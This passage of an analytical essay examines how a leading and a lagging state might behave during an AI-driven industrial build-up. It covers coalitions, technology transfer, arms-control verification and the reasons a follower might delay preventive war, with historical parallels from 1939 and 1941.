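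Fearon thinks major wars are still possible despite nuclear weapons, because the side that cares more about an issue may accept a higher risk of nuclear war than a richer opponent will. A follower that thought it was weakening might therefore start a fight over a place it cared about greatly, such as Taiwan, while it still had strong conventional forces nearby. That seems more plausible than a sudden attack on the leader's own territory.

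### Allies, copying and a share of the gains

States have long formed coalitions against rising powers. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of world output, its main rival has 20 and everyone else has the remaining 40. The rival alone is half the leader's size, but a coalition of the rival and everyone else is one and a half times the leader's size. Suppose the leader then grows eightfold and the rival fourfold. If the allies have not automated and their output is unchanged, the leader is 2.7 times the size of the coalition. If they have grown as fast as the rival, it is only 1.3 times the size. Allies that had not automated would still be useful for their ports, minerals and chip equipment, but they could not close the gap in output.

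The follower would want to share its robots and AI with its allies, even if that meant giving up some control over the technology. The leader would try to split the coalition by offering individual members cheap machines or access to its market. Each member would also prefer to leave the work of opposing the leader to the others. Coalitions have had these problems for centuries, but a slow build-up gives governments several years to work on them, which a sudden leap in software might not.

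A follower can also try to copy the leader faster, so that the leader has more weapons but not much better ones. It could offer the leader's engineers higher pay while they still matter, buy samples of every new machine, and pool its findings with its allies.

The leader could reduce the danger by giving up part of its gains. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, which lowered the rivals' incentive to attack. In an automated economy, the leader could supply the follower with robots and machine tools. If this kept the follower's later chance of winning at 40 per cent instead of 10, the follower in the first example would attack only if war destroyed less than about 29 per cent of the value, compared with 76 per cent without the transfer. Machines on the follower's soil would be a better guarantee than shares in the leader's companies, which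 the leader could confiscate.

The leader would worry that the follower might use the machines to make weapons. Either side may refuse even a small concession if it could lead to larger ones. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

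RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient, so that the country can be safe without winning an all-out race and can rely less on the other side's promises. A follower could apply the idea to its whole economy by stockpiling parts, spreading out its power supply and protecting its nuclear forces in the ways already described. These measures would frighten the leader less than new missiles would.

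### What could the two sides verify?

Limits on production are hard to write because the same factory can make tractors or tanks. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely mixed that inspectors would have to see secrets no government wants to reveal. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks. General-purpose robots would present the same difficulty, since a new program could switch them from making cars to making missiles.

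Finished weapons would be easier to limit than factories, because inspectors can count interceptors in orbit or large warships, and each side would have some warning if the other began to build more. That warning would be shorter than it is today, since an automated economy might produce in months what a modern arms industry makes in ten years. Inspectors would therefore also need to watch explosives plants, launch sites and other facilities that robots could not quickly hide. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it obeyed the rules. AI inspectors might be able to check factory records in a similar way, if both sides trusted them.

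An agreement about AI alone could even start a contest of scale. In a Lawfare podcast from August 2026, Kokotajlo describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. He now thinks that strong domestic rules might have to come first. If such a deal succeeded, it would create a plateau by political choice, giving both countries ten years to build robots and power stations. Unless the deal covered those too, either country could still seek a lead in production.

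*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that shared risks could create the conditions for cooperation. A RAND newsletter adds that cooperation will need careful diplomacy. A shared fear of runaway AI would help less at a plateau, where each side mainly fears the other.

### Why a follower might wait

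The follower may not believe that it is falling behind. Economists' forecasts of AI's effects range from a few per cent of extra output to output doubling every year, and a government would need great confidence in the higher forecasts to start a war over them. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, and none was confident that they could predict how AI would develop. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, called the problem "massive uncertainty". RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished in Argentina, notes that uncertainty can make preventive action more tempting but can also discourage leaders from taking great risks. In a contest of production, waiting a year would remove some of that uncertainty, because the follower could see whether the factories were multiplying.

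A follower may also wait because it hopes to catch up. Suppose the follower in the first example thinks it has an even chance of catching up completely, and otherwise expects its chance of winning to fall to 10 per cent. It would then attack only if war destroyed less than about 57 per cent of the value, rather than 76 per cent. If it attacked and failed, it would lose both its existing industry and the chance to catch up. A follower with nuclear weapons already has protection against the worst outcome, and starting a war would put that protection at risk.

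Trade gives the follower another reason to wait, because buying cheap robots and medicines from the leader may make it richer every year even as its relative position worsens. But *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites research showing that trade supports peace only if countries don't fear being cut off. It also notes that large, rapid economic shifts have been very rare, so there are few past cases to suggest how a government would behave during an industrial explosion.

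The leader's preventive measures could remove these reasons for waiting. An embargo ends the gains from trade and makes catching up less likely, and a missile shield weakens the follower's confidence in its deterrent. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from the United States and had about two years' supply in stock. The American economy was about five times as large as Japan's, and many Japanese leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but Japan attacked in December, while it still had fuel.
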